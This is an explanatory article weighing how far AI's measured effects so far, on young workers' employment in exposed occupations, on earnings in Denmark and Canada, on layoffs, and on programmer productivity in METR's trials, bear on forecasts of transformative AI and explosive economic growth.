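# AI's Social Effects So Far as Evidence for Forecasting Transformative Change

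## What is being forecast and what counts as evidence

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write text, produce computer code and answer questions came into general use after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Researchers have since had about four years to measure changes in employment, in how quickly people finish particular tasks, in how people write, and in institutions such as schools and courts. In that time, some economists and AI researchers have predicted that AI will change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Others expect an economic gain so small that it would hardly be noticeable in growth statistics.

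The abilities of AI systems have risen quickly, but most of their measured effects remain modest. *Tracking the economic singularity*, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly reading of twelve indicators for the US economy, reports that AI has advanced at a pace few people anticipated. Its update of 1 July 2026 nevertheless found no decisive evidence of an economic transformation, and output growth was still close to its historical average.

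Expert opinion shows the same gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 forecasters with a record of high accuracy and 401 members of the public, conducted from October 2025 to February 2026. The economists gave a 61% probability to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Even the moderate scenario includes AI that completes coding tasks that would take a person five days. Yet the median economist expected the US economy to grow by only 2.5% a year. The working paper behind the survey, which has the same title, compares that figure with typical forecasts from government agencies and private firms of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

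People interpret this gap in opposite ways. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the disagreement largely to "weak links", the steps in production that AI does not speed up and that hold back the rest. Economists regard them as a serious constraint on growth. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), from the economics blog Conversable Economist, accepts rapid technical advance and major social change but still expects total growth to look modest for as long as a couple of decades. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) judges that present data favour the sceptics, "but only for now".

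### The events that people forecast

The term transformative AI comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used it for AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that wording leaves a great deal to judgment, he added a more detailed version, which a technology meets if it fits any one of three descriptions:

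- AI systems could do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
- An AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself become the main driver of the transition.

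The detailed definition of transformative AI is mostly about what AI systems can do, while the rough one is about what happens to the world. Karnofsky noted that neither strictly implies the other. One forecaster may therefore watch capability tests while another watches wages and output, and both can claim to be tracking transformative AI.

Many readers took "transformative AI" to mean something much smaller than its users intended. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, attributed part of the confusion to popular talk of a "4th industrial revolution". To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the first Industrial Revolution was much larger than the change that came with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or the later "industrial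 revolutions" that commentators count. He added that AI might more or less lock in an impact of this size decades before most of it arrives, just as the Industrial Revolution's eventual impact may have been all but guaranteed by 1810. This matters for anyone looking for early signs, because an observer in 1810 would have found little of that impact to measure.

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) fairly objects that it is far from obvious what it would mean for advances in AI to cause change "comparable to the industrial revolution". The Stanford researchers narrow the phrase a little by requiring change at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution in a vastly shorter time. This is now a common meaning of the term, but it still includes no number that an economist could check.

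An economic singularity is a narrower idea that concerns only growth. Computer scientists had already used "singularity" for the point at which machines surpass human intelligence and human work makes no difference to the economy. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, gave the word an economic meaning, a point at which rapid growth in computation and AI crosses some boundary and economic growth then accelerates sharply as improvements cascade through the economy. The growth rate itself keeps rising, as in Shenk's illustration, where growth is 2% in the first year, 8% in the fifth and 25% in the tenth. Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won the Nobel Prize, devised tests for an approaching singularity and concluded that it was not near.

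*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year. The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, so explosive growth would be about ten times faster.

Growth rates are easier to grasp as doubling times. If an economy grows at a constant annual rate g, its doubling time in years is ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g), which is 35 years at 2% and 2.6 years at 30%. Davidson's shorter *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) illustrates the faster rate with two examples. The electrification of Britain and the United States, which he dates from 1880 to 1950, would have taken seven years. Going from the first commercial mobile phone in 1983 to some 3.5 billion smartphone users in 2021 would have taken four. By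 Davidson's rough history, world output took hundreds of years to double before about 1700 and 20 to 30 years by 1900. Explosive growth would thus speed up growth by a similar proportion as industrialisation did, but from today's much faster pace.

The three terms overlap but are not interchangeable. Ajeya Cotra used "transformative AI" for AI that drives world growth to about 20–30% a year, which is nearly the same as explosive growth. Under Karnofsky's definition, however, AI could transform society through surveillance or weapons without explosive growth, and an analyst who looked only at output would miss it.

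### How far apart the forecasts are

Shenk, a policy researcher at RAND, collected forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade and found a range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points. Daron Acemoglu of MIT is near the bottom, with a projected gain in US productivity of 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07 points a year. Models from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, barely reach 0.5 points a year, and the bank Goldman Sachs projects 1.5 points. Scenarios by Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia reach total growth of 18% a year. Shenk calls the gap between Acemoglu and Korinek 25-fold, but that compares Acemoglu's ten-year total with Korinek's annual rate. The ratio of the annual figures is nearer 250. Even these are only loosely comparable, because Acemoglu's is a projection of productivity and Korinek's is the upper end of a set of scenarios for output.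 Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, saw no sign that the two sides were converging.

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Size after ten years (start = 1) | Where the rate appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 35 years | 1.2 | Typical medium-run forecast for the US, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* |
| 2.5% | 28 years | 1.3 | Economists' median forecast for the US, Forecasting Research Institute |
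| 3.0% | 23 years | 1.3 | World economy since 1900, Davidson |
| 3.5% | 20 years | 1.4 | Economists' forecast for the US if AI progress is rapid, Forecasting Research Institute |
| 18% | 4.2 years | 5.2 | Korinek's fastest scenarios, Shenk |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 | Threshold for explosive growth, Davidson |

The estimates differ partly because of method. Benjamin Verschuere and Angus Cameron, whose working paper ProMarket summarised in 2026, criticise economists for estimating growth, jobs and prices separately, with no single framework to reconcile them. They also think modellers focus on what AI can do now and neglect how fast it will spread.

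Davidson's explosive growth requires AI that can replace human workers in most jobs, including doing cutting-edge research, starting businesses and running factories. He put at least 10% on explosive growth this century. That figure is roughly the product of a probability above 30% that such AI arrives early enough and a probability above one third that explosive growth then follows. The economists in the 2025–26 survey thought the second step very unlikely. They gave a 14% probability to a rapid scenario in which AI runs companies as well as a competent chief executive and robots do nearly all industrial work faster than people. Their median forecast for that scenario was 3.5% growth, with an 80% range for 2050 of 1.0% to 7.0%. In the survey paper, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagree mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and much less about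 how soon it will come.

The effects researchers have measured over the past four years come from AI that does not meet Davidson's condition. They are relevant to his second step only if weaker systems are a guide to what much stronger ones would do, and the sceptics and the optimists disagree about that.

### Terms for effects and for predictions

AI exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is already doing. Researchers usually build the score by breaking the occupation into tasks and judging each one separately. Scores for potential and actual use can differ widely. For example, an accountant whose employer forbids AI tools may score high on potential use and near zero on actual use. Neither score shows whether employers will cut jobs, since a firm whose staff work faster may take on more work.

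Diffusion is the spread of a technology from first availability to routine use. Its measured length depends on the start and end dates the analyst chooses. Shenk says that electrification took 40 years, whereas Davidson's dates for it span 70.

Growth in total factor productivity is the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital don't explain. Suppose output grows by 3% in a year when capital grows by 4% and hours worked by 1%. If owners of capital receive 40% of income and workers 60%, capital accounts for 1.6 points of the growth (0.4 × 4) and labour for 0.6 (0.6 × 1). The remaining 0.8 points are growth in total factor productivity. This matters for AI because a rush to build data centres can raise output without increasing this remainder.

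A reference class is the set of past cases with which a forecaster groups a new one. A forecaster taking the outside view predicts from how those cases turned out, while one taking the inside view starts from the workings of the case itself, for example from a model of what happens to growth when machines can do research. The outside view depends heavily on the choice of class, even though it sounds more cautious. One participant in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a published debate on explosive growth, grouped AI with electricity, modern chemistry and computers, none of which moved US growth far from about 2% a year. Davidson uses a longer history, in which growth has sped up perhaps a hundredfold since the earliest times, and this makes acceleration look more normal.

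### From an observed effect to a forecast

Forecasting what AI will do from what it has done takes six steps, and each can fail in its own way.

1. Measure a change, such as a fall in the hiring of junior programmers. The data may miss part of it, as output statistics miss much of the value of free services.
2. Attribute the change to AI, usually by comparing affected workers with similar unaffected ones. Something else, such as a rise in interest rates, may have hit the affected group harder.
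3. Add the effects up across the economy. A large effect in a small occupation barely moves the total: copywriters are about 0.17% of the US workforce.
4. Project the total forward. The trend may bend, and AI itself may improve.
5. Compare the result with earlier technologies. The choice of cases can settle the answer in advance.
6. Revise a probability. The observation may be almost as likely if transformation is coming as if it is not, in which case the forecast should hardly move.

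Careful people have made mistakes at the fourth step. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, recall that the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-shaped curve to internet adoption in 2005 and expected use to level off at around 72%. Use in the United States is now about 92%. Modis had presented the figure as notional, and his model was sensible for a quantity that cannot exceed 100%.

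Some forecasts bypass much of this sequence. Davidson's starts from growth theory and ten thousand years of growth history, so a 2025 study of call centres or law firms has little bearing on it. Fisher and Severini, who work on government at Georgetown University, go further and argue that the whole dispute rests on assumptions no experiment can settle, such as how far ahead it is reasonable to predict and whether technical progress tends to accelerate. Shenk at least partly disagrees, because he thinks existing statistics could distinguish between the rival forecasts. He suggests watching wage gaps between occupations, AI adoption in heavily regulated sectors such as health care, and patents per dollar of research spending.

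Shenk's defence of the fast forecasts depends on the sixth step. People who predict explosive growth, he writes, "are not making a claim about 2026", so flat statistics in 2026 do not refute them. This is true, but they could give the same reply in 2028 and 2030 unless they say when they expect the effects to appear. Shenk also says that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, which is too strong. Anyone who gave even a small chance to a visible acceleration by now should lower their estimate a little when none appears. How much depends on how large that chance was, and few forecasters have written it down.

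## AI's measured effects on employment

Researchers have found no sign that AI has reduced total employment in the United States, Denmark or Canada. They disagree about its effect on people in their early twenties seeking work in occupations such as programming and customer service, where AI can already do many of the tasks. US employers have cut back on hiring them since 2022. It is hard to tell whether AI is the reason, because over the same period interest rates rose, companies corrected for a pandemic hiring boom and remote work became common.

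### How researchers look for an effect

Researchers cannot observe what employment would have been without AI, so they estimate it from employment among workers whom AI should hardly affect.

Researchers start by scoring occupations for AI exposure. Eloundou and colleagues published one widely used set of scores in the journal *Science* in 2024. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 rate how far large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could take over each task that the US government's O*NET database lists for an occupation. Researchers then rank the occupations by their overall score and divide them into fifths. Other scores measure actual use. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes figures on which occupational tasks people use Claude for and whether they hand the task over or work on it with Claude's help.

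The next step is to compare employment before and after November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. A fall in exposed occupations proves little by itself, because a recession would cause one too. Researchers therefore subtract the change in less exposed occupations over the same period. This method is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (less exposed after − less exposed before)

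The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, but not shocks that affected the exposed occupations more, so the estimate measures AI's effect only if the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. Researchers can't test that directly and can only check whether the groups moved in parallel in earlier years. The subtraction also removes any effect that AI has on both groups. If AI made every employer equally cautious about hiring, a difference-in-differences estimate would be zero.

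### Young workers in US payroll records

The most discussed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with over 26 million US workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4%. The three Stanford economists concluded that AI had not displaced workers across the economy, and they cite a Budget Lab at Yale assessment as consistent with this.

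Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report this 21-percentage-point gap as a 19% shortfall, because employment in the most exposed occupations is at 89% of its starting level and would be at 110% if it had kept pace (89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Among those aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%.

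The gap comes from hiring. Since 2022, hiring and separations (people leaving jobs, willingly or not) have both fallen for all ages. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. A wave of dismissals would have had the opposite effect. Hiring of young workers fell more in the exposed occupations. A fall in hiring quickly reduces employment in this age group, because most people who were 22 to 25 in November 2022 had turned 26 by June 2026, and newcomers had to replace them.

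Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's figures to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude from those where they mostly work alongside it. For each standard deviation increase in handing tasks over, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10%, and the effect shrank steadily with age. Where people mostly worked alongside Claude, young workers' employment showed no clear change, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster. This age pattern is harder to explain by interest rates or remote work than the overall gap is. However, the usage figures cover only one company's products, and Claude itself classified the conversations.

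Pay has changed little. Base salaries followed similar paths in occupations more and less exposed to AI, although the payroll data leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs.

The headline figures in successive versions of the paper, 13%, 16% and 19%, are not comparable. The 13% (data to July 2025) and the 16% that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported in November 2025 came from regressions that adjusted for shocks to individual firms, while the 19% has no such adjustment. Under the new method, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026, so it grew by four points in eleven months, not the six points between the first and last headline figures.

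Brynjolfsson and colleagues prefer the new figure because it "requires no modeling choices", though someone still has to choose the exposure scores and the cutoff for "exposed". The new figure also doesn't adjust for differences between firms. If young people in exposed occupations tend to work for firms that had a bad few years for other reasons, their losses are wrongly counted as effects of exposure. The firm-adjusted estimates in the 2026 version still point to a decline, but their precision varies with the sample, and they changed more than the new figure did when the data were prepared differently.

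A shortfall of this size is compatible with healthy growth in total employment. In November 2022, the two most exposed fifths of occupations employed about 57% of the sample's 22- to 25-year-olds, so a 21-point gap there equals about 12% of the age group's employment. The age group makes up less than 10% of the sample, so the missing young workers amount to at most 1.2% of all employment in it. Total employment in the sample grew by about five times that amount over the period.

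The national share is probably smaller. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their data against the American Community Survey, a large official household survey, for 2022 to 2024. Among young workers, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll sample and 2.2 points in the survey. If that six-to-one ratio still held, the missing jobs would be about 0.2% of national employment. Flat total employment is therefore poor evidence that AI has not affected young workers. But even a large effect on young workers is a very small effect on the economy, so a forecast of transformative change would require the effect to spread well beyond them.

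### Other explanations for the gap

The US central bank began to raise interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates make firms more careful about hiring, which often affects novices first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether this explained the gap, using existing estimates of how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. The occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure, and controlling for rate sensitivity left the gap unchanged. The gap also kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall. However, the sensitivity estimates date from before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that make goods, so they may not capture how the 2022 increases affected software firms and other employers of office workers.

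The pandemic hiring boom is a more serious rival explanation. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the first 13 points of the fall to the end of the boom and count the other 17 as a decline below the old level. They argue that a correction would have stopped around late 2022, when the gap returned to its starting point. But a correction can overshoot. Separations have fallen, so employees hired in the boom are keeping their jobs longer, which leaves fewer openings for newcomers. This may affect exposed occupations more, because many of their entrants arrive at 22 or later, after college. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that need no degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds. Leaving out computer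 occupations or technology firms also made little difference.

Harvard economist David Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT came out. "I think it's more like remote work," he says of the cause. The article also cites an analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that can be done remotely and that AI did not explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment. The timing Deming describes is good evidence that AI did not start the decline in hiring. It is weaker evidence for remote work, because the decline also began soon after the first interest rate increase.

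Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap also appears in occupations that people cannot do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists. Their estimate fell only slightly when they controlled for remote work. Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job postings, found that remote work accounts for much more of the link. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could on payroll data and got a different result, so the disagreement seems to come from differences in the data. The effects of AI and remote work may also be hard to separate, because firms that took up remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI.

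Education changes the estimate far more than anything else. The table gives the estimated difference in employment growth, in percentage points, between the most and the least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25, from November 2022 to June 2026. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Occupational factor held constant | Firms tracked since 2018 | Firms tracked since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
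| None | −17.9 (3.6) | −19.3 (3.3) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (4.1) | −17.4 (3.8) |
| Share of job postings offering remote work | −15.2 (4.6) | −18.5 (4.7) |
| Whether the work can be done from home | −17.3 (4.0) | −17.1 (3.7) |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 (5.3) | −5.9 (7.5) |
| Interest rates, remote job postings and college share together | −8.0 (5.7) | −5.1 (7.5) |

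Holding the share of college graduates constant halves the gap in one sample and cuts it by more than two thirds in the other. If young graduates are struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic, these smaller gaps are the right ones. But language models are best at the kind of written-down knowledge that colleges teach, so holding education constant may remove part of AI's effect, in which case the original, larger gaps are right. The payroll data are too imprecise to show which reading is correct. With all three factors held constant and firms tracked since 2018, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −19 to +3 points, which includes both the full gap and no gap.

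The payroll sample also overrepresents large firms and workers in exposed occupations. In professional, information and financial services, it agrees closely with the American Community Survey, with a gap of 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. The two diverge in education, health care and public administration, where the payroll gap is 7 points but exposed occupations grew 25 points faster in the survey. Changes in how the Census Bureau weighted its 2024 survey explain some of this divergence.

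Other US evidence is inconclusive. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), Johnston and Makridis found that AI exposure was associated with higher employment in US data up to 2024. Tucker found that early-career hiring fell in exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT's release, but some of those declines may have begun earlier.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, not causal, which is fair. The decline in young workers' employment in AI-exposed occupations is well documented, at least in ADP's client firms, but AI could account for most of it or very little.

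### Comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not

Exposure scores identify jobs that AI could affect. A more direct test is whether employment changed where employers adopted AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not match firms to records of AI use because ADP removes its clients' names. As the closest available substitute, they grouped US states by how much residents use Claude. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell by about 19% in the states with the heaviest use and fell least in the states with the lightest use. This fits an AI effect, but those states may differ in many other ways.

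Denmark has the records that ADP lacks. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, worked with its national statistics office to survey people in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists, customer support staff and teachers. In late 2024 they received answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. They linked these to the monthly earnings and hours in government registers, up to December 2024. Their main equation, slightly simplified, is

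Y_it = α_i + λ_t·X_i + Σ_τ β_τ·A_i·1[t = τ] + ε_it

Y_it is the earnings of worker i in month t, and α_i is a constant for each worker that accounts for lasting differences between workers. X_i is the worker's occupation, age, gender and experience, whose effects on earnings can vary by month. A_i equals 1 if the worker uses chatbots at work and 0 otherwise, and the bracketed term equals 1 only in month τ. Each β_τ measures how much chatbot users' earnings changed relative to non-users' between November 2022 and month τ.

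Registers show that chatbot users already earned more than similar non-users before ChatGPT existed, so a simple comparison would overstate the effect of chatbots. Users earned about 9% more than similar non-users if their employers encouraged chatbots, and about 4% more if they did not. Once Humlum and Vestergaard allowed for the earlier difference, the effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and they could rule out average effects larger than 2%. The result held for daily users and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day.

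Humlum and Vestergaard found that early-career employment in exposed occupations has declined in Denmark much as in the United States, but that it did not decline more at workplaces that encourage chatbot use. Their estimates rule out an effect of more than a third of a percentage point on the early-career share of employment. About 43% of workplaces encourage chatbot use, so adoption could explain at most 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33) of a total decline of about 0.6 points. They call this a small fraction, though the upper bound is nearly a quarter of the decline.

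This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the decline, because Denmark has the same pattern and the firms using AI did not produce it. It has two important gaps. The data stop in December 2024, and the US shortfall has widened since. Also, firms that have not adopted AI may stop recruiting juniors because they expect AI to do their work soon, which would push the difference between adopters and non-adopters towards zero, as Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge. They reply that an effect on non-adopters should have shown up somewhere, but the 11 occupations kept a stable 20% share of the country's hours and earnings, and 99.5% of non-users said that chatbots had not affected their pay. That is convincing for total hours and pay but less so for hiring freezes, since a survey of employees leaves out the people whom employers did not hire. Chandar and Klein Teeselink, whom Brynjolfsson and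 colleagues cite, list anticipation among the standing problems of adoption studies, together with poor measurement and the fact that firms choose whether to adopt.

AI had still changed how Danish employees worked. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces with active AI policies had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output, and 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other work. Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other employed Danes' earnings, but too few switched to raise average earnings.

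Similarly, Statistics Canada found that almost 90% of Canadian firms that had adopted AI reported no change in employment, according to *AI on the Horizon*, by the Canadian research organisation Signal49.

### Graduates in 2026 and hiring in Canada

Much of the evidence so far predates the most capable systems, so the summer of 2026 was a useful test. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate, to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher from June to August than in the rest of the year, because a new class is looking for work, so they compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers.

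Unemployment among young graduates did not jump, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking, whom the official rate leaves out. This made the rate nearly two points higher, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. They did find some sign that unemployment was higher where remote work was more available.

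Their result is compatible with the payroll findings. A graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a shop instead counts as employed in the household survey but as missing from the exposed occupations in the payroll analysis. The design is also better suited to detecting a sudden change in 2026 than a gradual one. If AI had been gradually slowing graduate hiring since 2023, the earlier summers would already include part of the effect, and 2026 would look normal compared with them.

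Two policy groups reject AI as an explanation for rising unemployment among recent graduates more firmly than their evidence allows. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has also risen for young people without degrees, which is a good point. It also notes that 85% of young graduates work in occupations that have grown strongly, but this is weak evidence about entry-level jobs, since an occupation can grow while employers recruit only experienced people. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* argues that graduates were losing their advantage before ChatGPT, and its figures support this. The gap between the employment rates of recent graduates and of all workers peaked at 12.1 points in the summer of 2021 and had narrowed by 0.6 points when ChatGPT came out. But it narrowed by another full point in the following year,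 so the decline sped up after ChatGPT's release.

Canada shows the opposite pattern, with youth hiring falling less in jobs that AI might take over than in jobs with low AI exposure. According to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, Statistics Canada examined labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026 and found no broad evidence that AI had reduced hiring or increased separations. Among workers aged 15 to 29 in jobs with low AI exposure, the hiring rate fell from 4.0% in the six months before November 2022 to 3.3% in the six months before August 2026. In jobs that AI might take over, it fell from 3.2% to 3.0%, a drop 0.5 percentage points smaller.

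Few people would conclude that AI protected those jobs. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the study, points to US tariffs, immigration and rapid population growth, any of which could have done more harm to low-exposure work, such as jobs in shops and restaurants. Causes other than AI could also explain apparent negative effects. In jobs that involve a lot of coding, the Canadian hiring rate fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had exceeded 5% around 2020 and 2021. In *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, published in January, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) gave the same warning about competing causes.

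Economists at the Bank of Canada come closer to the US finding. They estimate that the risk of unemployment has risen for workers in occupations highly exposed to AI, mainly because unemployed people in those fields take longer to find work rather than because more people lose their jobs. But they date the rise from 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release.

### Layoffs and missing jobs

Layoffs that employers attribute to AI get more publicity than any of these estimates, but their number is small. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that has tracked US layoffs since 1989, put them at about 55,000 in 2025, according to ABC Money's *How AI Is Quietly Eliminating 10,000 White-Collar Jobs a Month* (2026). SmarterArticles' *Mass AI Job Losses Have Not Arrived* (2026) reports an estimate by *The Economist* that AI had created about a million US jobs since mid-2023, against some 200,000 layoffs.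 Planned layoffs exceed those reported so far. In a Duke University survey of 750 finance chiefs, 44% intended some AI-related layoffs in 2026, and ABC Money reports that the survey's estimate for the whole economy is about 502,000 jobs.

These counts depend on the reasons employers give, which may be self-serving. When the payments company Block cut more than 4,000 jobs in February 2026 and credited AI, its share price rose by 24%. That could encourage other executives to credit AI for cuts they planned for other reasons. The counts also omit companies that leave posts empty. The payroll evidence points to an effect on hiring rather than dismissals, so layoff counts are a poor measure of it. The exception is California, where Hyman and colleagues found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

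Estimates of missing jobs try to include the posts that employers never filled. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, published one in November 2026. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million fewer than it would have had if they had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019. The two organisations' researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of pandemic over-hiring may account for part of the difference.

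The estimated shortfall depends heavily on the assumed trend, because small changes in the growth rate add up over a projection of nearly seven years. Assuming that white-collar employment would have grown a quarter of a percentage point a year more slowly than it did from 2005 to 2019 reduces the shortfall to just under a million jobs, and assuming about 0.7 points slower growth eliminates it. Such a slowdown could happen without AI, because employment in every occupation grows more slowly when fewer people enter the labour force. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. That comparison assumes no trend, but it starts soon after the hiring boom, which makes the fall look larger.

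The same report also compares industries, which is more useful for judging AI's role. In industries with widespread AI use, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while in the economy as a whole it hardly changed. But that average includes 2021 and 2022, when employers were hiring entry-level workers unusually fast.

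## From faster tasks to productivity statistics

AI could greatly raise output without changing how many people have jobs if workers produced more per hour. Researchers have measured large gains on single tasks, but the gains are smaller for finished products and smaller still for the whole economy. US productivity growth has picked up modestly since 2023, and economists disagree about the cause.

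### Trials on single tasks

The early trials gave the most striking results. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers raced to write a small web server, some with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer types. Becker, Rush and colleagues put the speedup at 56% in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), but noted that the task was unlike most software work and probably resembled much of the AI model's training data.

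Many later experiments have the same weakness. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review, classes tasks as simple or complex by how much knowledge and context they need, how clear the goal is and how far they depend on other tasks. More than 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks. The review reports productivity gains of about 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in field experiments, where people do their ordinary work. Gains were generally lower in natural experiments, where researchers study a change in AI use they did not arrange.

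This decline is expected given the study designs. Researchers running a controlled trial choose a task that suits the tool and make sure people try it, whereas people in a workplace have to work out for themselves when AI helps, and some never use it. The gains in the simple tasks also went mostly to inexperienced and weaker workers, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that some of them may have submitted AI output unchanged. Gains made that way depend on the AI's answer being good enough by itself, so they may not carry over to work where someone has to judge and adapt the answer.

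### Experienced programmers in METR's trials

Becker and colleagues work at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They recruited 16 programmers who had spent an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and contribute to. The programmers listed 246 real bug fixes and new features, which took about two hours each on average, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. Chance then decided, task by task, whether they could use it. Most of those who could use AI worked in Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and chose Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers estimated

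S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI not allowed) − 1

so that a negative S means AI saved time. Because the programmers defined each task before the draw, they could not look more productive merely by writing longer code or splitting a job into smaller pieces. Other field studies, which counted lines of code or numbers of submitted changes and found increases of 14–51%, had no such safeguard.

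S was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%, so AI made the programmers slower. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts were also wrong, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine learning specialists 38%. The programmers could choose not to use AI on any task, so they must often have used it where it did not help.

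Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the study that might explain the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed. Many of these were specific to people who knew a mature, demanding project very well, and the paper warned against concluding that AI is useless in other settings or that later models would have the same effect. Participants' estimates of how much time AI saved them were wrong by nearly 40 percentage points, which matters beyond this study because many estimates of AI's effect on work rely on such self-reports.

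The follow-up shows how quickly such a result can become outdated and how hard it has become to get a new one. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a larger trial with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning programmers took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and the returning group's interval overlaps slightly with the one from the first trial, so even the change from slower to faster is uncertain.

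METR doubts its own figures because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though this may also have been because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. If AI saves 60% of the time on half of a programmer's tasks and 10% on the other half, the average saving is 35%. If the programmer withholds half of the tasks in the first group, the measured saving falls to about 27%. Other programmers ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard to tell how long any one task had taken.

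METR therefore believes that the true effect is probably larger than its estimate. This is convincing for time spent but less so for the value of the work, because some programmers told METR that they now picked different tasks to suit AI, and that the quality of the finished code differed between the two conditions.

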